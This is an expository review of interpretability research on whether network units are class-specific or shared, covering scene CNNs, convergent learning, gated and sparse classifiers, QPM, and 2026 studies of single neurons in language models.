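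### Objects in a network that learned only scenes

A unit can have a clear meaning without being specific to one class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a network like AlexNet on 2.4 million photographs, each labelled with one of 205 scenes, such as bedroom or art gallery, but not with the objects it contained. They compared it with a network of the same design trained on ImageNet.

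Crowd workers judged each unit's top 60 image regions, and their judgements gave the unit a precision score. In each layer, about 60 per cent of units had a precision above 75 per cent. The workers also identified the type of thing a unit's regions had in common, from simple colours and lines to objects and whole scenes. Units for objects were more common in later layers. The scene network had more of them than the ImageNet network, although only the ImageNet network had learned from object labels.

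In a scene network, a unit that detects an object is usually shared between classes, because the same objects appear in many scenes. For example, removing the bed unit made the network worse at recognizing both youth hostels and bedrooms. The label "bed" also explains more than "bedroom" would, because it names something in the picture that the network might have used to classify the scene.

To check whether the network relied on objects, Zhou and colleagues deleted parts of each photograph one at a time until the network got the scene wrong. At each step, they deleted the part that least affected the score for the correct scene. The bed remained in 87 per cent of the reduced bedroom pictures, compared with 28 per cent for walls and 21 per cent for windows. Paintings remained in 81 per cent of the reduced art gallery pictures.

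The labels describe only the top 60 regions, and supposed detectors often miss most examples of their object. Scenes are also an unusually favourable case because they consist of things that already have names. Zhou and colleagues point out that the parts that matter for recognising an object may not have names. For example, a digit network might share a unit for a combination of strokes that is useful for recognising threes, fives and eights but hard to describe.

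### Would the label apply to another network?

A unit's label is more useful if it describes something that training reliably produces. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four slightly modified AlexNets on ImageNet from different random starts. All four were between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent accurate. They then measured how strongly each unit's activations in one network correlated with those of each unit in the same layer of another.

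Two methods paired the units. One gave each unit its most correlated partner, even if several units shared that partner. The other used each partner only once and maximised the total correlation. For many units, both methods chose the same partner. In the first convolutional layer, the correlation with the best partner ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had almost exact counterparts and others did not. On average, units matched best in the first convolutional layer and worst in the fourth.

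Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that networks can use different numbers of units for the same information. If one network has six units for human faces and another has five, the sixth unit is matched with an almost unrelated one. When they relaxed the one-to-one rule, they found small groups of units that corresponded across networks even though the individual units did not. They conclude that the networks encode some information in single units and some across small groups of units.

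When units recur across training runs only as a group, a label for one unit partly reflects that network's random initialization, so it makes more sense to label the group. This applies to both class-specific and shared units. For example, six units for one digit could divide up its handwriting styles differently in every run.

### Giving each class its own filters

Some researchers have trained networks to have the arrangement they consider easier to read. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, added a table of gates to the last convolutional layer. The gate $g_{jk}$ is a number between 0 and 1 for class $j$ and unit $k$. On an image of class $j$, the gated network replaces the activation $a_k$ with $g_{jk}\,a_k$, so it has to recognise a plane using only the units that are open to planes.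 The full objective for an image of class $y$ is

$$-\log p_y \;-\; \lambda_1 \log p_y^{\text{gated}} \;+\; \lambda_2\, d,$$

where $p_y$ and $p_y^{\text{gated}}$ are the probabilities of the correct class without and with the gates, and $d$ is a penalty that applies when the gates add up to more than a set limit. Each unit must be fully open to at least one class, but similar classes can share units. Training alternates between gated and ordinary epochs. The gates depend on the correct label, so the finished network runs without them.

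Accuracy changed little on the two smaller tasks.

| Dataset | Network | With gated training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 91.92% | 91.69% |
| Six animals from PASCAL VOC | ResNet152 | 85.18% | 84.47% |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 67.84% | 69.76% |

The ImageNet network lost almost 2 points of accuracy, although Liang and colleagues conclude that the method does not sacrifice accuracy. Its gated layer has 512 units for 1,000 classes, too few for each class to have its own. The gains on the other two datasets are small enough to be sampling error. Even so, no loss on CIFAR-10 is a good result, because rewarding class selectivity in the last three layers of a ResNet20 had lowered accuracy immediately. The gates affect only one layer and leave some room for sharing. In a typical CIFAR-10 network, each class had about six units to itself, and the remaining four of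 the 64 served several classes.

The best evidence that gated training makes decisions easier to trace comes from an ablation. Removing the units whose gates were more than half open to planes left the gated network unable to recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise planes without the tenth of its units that were most active on them. Listing the "plane units" would therefore identify what the gated network needs to recognise planes, but not what the ordinary one needs.

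Liang and colleagues also tested how well a single unit's feature map locates the animal in a picture. For cats, the overlap between the map's active area and the area the cat occupies, divided by their combined area, averaged 0.47 with gated training and 0.38 without. The gates may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also froze more layers in the gated network and used a higher learning rate for its gated epochs. A map that covers the whole cat shows where the cat is, but not which of its features the network used.

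### Reusing a few features for many classes

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the hidden units of trained networks as they were and changed only the output weights. They fitted new weights $v$ with a penalty called the elastic net,

$$\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum v^2 + \alpha \sum |v|\right].$$

The squared term shrinks large weights, while the absolute-value term sets many weights to exactly zero. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, each class could then use only 20 to 30 of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer. The researchers measured accuracy using only the ten largest weights for each class, then using only the remaining weights, to see how much of the decision a short list of units can explain.

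| Output weights | All | Ten largest only | All except the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |

Sparse weights lower accuracy by 1.8 points, but with them, ten units per class account for almost everything the classifier does. In the ordinary network, a list of the ten most heavily weighted units would be a poor explanation, because the network still classifies more than half of the images correctly without them.

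Wong and colleagues then tested whether people understood the sparse classifier better. Participants saw pictures illustrating five units that the classifier used for an unnamed class, along with the output weights. They guessed which of three photographs the classifier would give the highest probability of belonging to that class. They were right 63 per cent of the time for the sparse classifier and 36 per cent for the ordinary one, where chance was 33 per cent.

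Both classifiers had the same hidden units, so the units had not become clearer. The classifiers differed in which units each class used and how many. Five units also make up a much larger part of a decision based on 25 units than of one based on 2,048. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow a decision better when it depends on few units, but it doesn't compare class-specific units with shared ones.

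The study also gives a practical reason to prefer shared units. Wong and colleagues wanted people to name the pattern that activates a unit, but pictures from a single class have many things in common, and only some of them affect the unit. They therefore showed people highly activating pictures from two classes, so that the pattern common to both would stand out. This would not work for a unit that responds to only one class.

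People found patterns such as a chain-link fence for the class "ballplayer" and water for the class "snorkel". The sparse classifier labelled other pictures "ballplayer" when the researchers edited in a fence and "snorkel" when they edited in water. Someone who had named the fence unit "ballplayer" would have missed that the network was relying on the fence.

Knowing what single units detect also helped explain mistakes. For more than 30 per cent of the sparse classifier's errors on ImageNet, setting one unit to zero corrected the answer. People who did not know the correct or predicted label judged that the pattern detected by the wrong class's top unit was present in about 71 per cent of the misclassified images, compared with 17 per cent for a randomly chosen unit.

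### Five features per class

Sparse output weights do not guarantee sharing. If the network has plenty of features to choose from, each class can have a few of its own. PIP-Net used 731 features for 200 species of birds, and many of them were class-specific. Norrenbrock and colleagues prevented this by also limiting the total. For the same 200 species, their method, QPM, keeps 50 of a ResNet50's 2,048 features and assigns five to each species, so each feature serves 20 species on average. The score for class $j$ is simply

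$$s_j = \sum_{k \in S_j} a_k,$$

where $S_j$ is its set of five features. No two classes can have the same set. The researchers first train an ordinary network, then solve an optimisation problem that favours features that correlate with their assigned classes and avoids choosing similar ones. Finally, they train the network further with the assignment fixed, so that each feature adapts to what its classes have in common.

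This makes classes easy to compare. In one example, a Rottweiler and a Doberman differ only in the feature for the head. Norrenbrock and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than other interpretable classifiers of this type, which narrows the accuracy gap with ordinary networks.

*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) applied the method to DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels. It kept DINOv2 frozen and trained a small network on top to produce the shared features. The resulting classifier was more accurate than an ordinary linear classifier on DINOv2's features, so five shared features per class can be enough for high accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours DINO-QPM, because its small network can transform DINOv2's features, which a linear classifier cannot do. In this system, Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their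 five features. The feature that identifies Brewer's blackbird focuses on the beak, which ornithologists also use to tell the two species apart.

A fixed number of features can be too few for a varied class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of pineapples, which ImageNet shows both peeled and growing in fields. With three classes and an average of five weights for each, a classifier can use at most 15 concepts. The paper instead proposes counting the concepts that contribute to each decision, based on the product of a concept's activation and its output weight. A class could then draw on many concepts as long as each image needs only a few.

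### Measures that assume an answer

The automated measures of interpretability in these studies cannot show which arrangement is easier to understand. Liang and colleagues averaged each unit's highest mutual information with any one class. In their CIFAR-10 networks, gated training raised this average from 0.11 to 0.16, which they count as an improvement. Zimmermann and colleagues measure "class-independence", the share of a feature's activation that falls outside its most relevant class, and also count an increase as an improvement. A unit that responds only to planes would score very well on the first measure and zero on the second. Each method can therefore look more interpretable than the other on its own measure.

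Tests on people avoid this circularity, but they need good controls. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos discuss heatmaps meant to show which parts of an image a network used. Some look almost the same after all the network's weights are randomized, and in one study they did not help people predict the network's answers. A label can similarly seem convincing without being true of the network.

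Leavitt and Morcos also warn that pictures of the input that most activates a unit encourage people to assume that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit does a separate part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network. Even the first assumption can be wrong, because if a unit responds to random visual noise, a method that searches for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square.

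### Are single units the right things to read?

Many interpretability researchers have doubted that single units have meanings, because so many units seem to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more features than units stores several unrelated features in the same units. Suppose a network has only units A and B. Cars activate both, cats activate only A, and boats activate only B. The combination of active units identifies the object, as long as a cat and a boat never appear together. But A responds to both cars and cats only because the network has too few units, and another training run might have paired cats and boats instead. If networks work this way, studying A by itself is a mistake, and researchers should first train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

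Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the evidence for this view. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the standard example in InceptionV1, an early ImageNet classifier, where a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog units. Researchers originally thought the network stored the car feature there for later units to recover, but Cammarata now reports that no later unit reads that combination. Another well-known unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata found that it detects a V shape that both have. The unit would then be shared but have a single meaning, which nobody had noticed.

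Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the retrained one. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had one unit for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate units for specific cars, so sharing depended partly on network size. Cammarata considers the units easy to interpret at every size.

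This part of the dispute bears most directly on image classifiers. Units in the last layer are one step from the class scores, so some may be easy to label only because they restate the output. Cammarata found the earlier layers broadly readable too, and this objection applies less to them. The essay presents its claims as a working hypothesis, and deciding which units are "easily interpretable" takes judgement.

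### What the language-model studies measured

Most of the other evidence from 2026 comes from language models, whose hidden units researchers usually call neurons. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These estimates depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

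Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each piece of text. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of those neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random and usually unrelated to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

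A small number of active neurons may also be less typical than this result suggests. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A person would therefore have more neurons to read in the larger model, even if each had a clear meaning.

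In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

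Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. It may therefore be possible to label single neurons even when no single neuron explains an answer.

Some researchers doubt that the new work changes much. The same news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center argues that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

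These percentages do not apply to image classifiers. A language model has no short list of classes, so a neuron with a single function is not necessarily a class-specific unit, and a function such as "adds the name John" has no equivalent in a classifier of ten digits. Shone and Dunlap's method can still be used on image classifiers, and it is much simpler to apply to a network with one hidden layer, where a unit's effect on every class can be read from its output weights. For example, a unit that responds to an odd mixture of digits might make sense if its only strong effect is to lower the score for eight.
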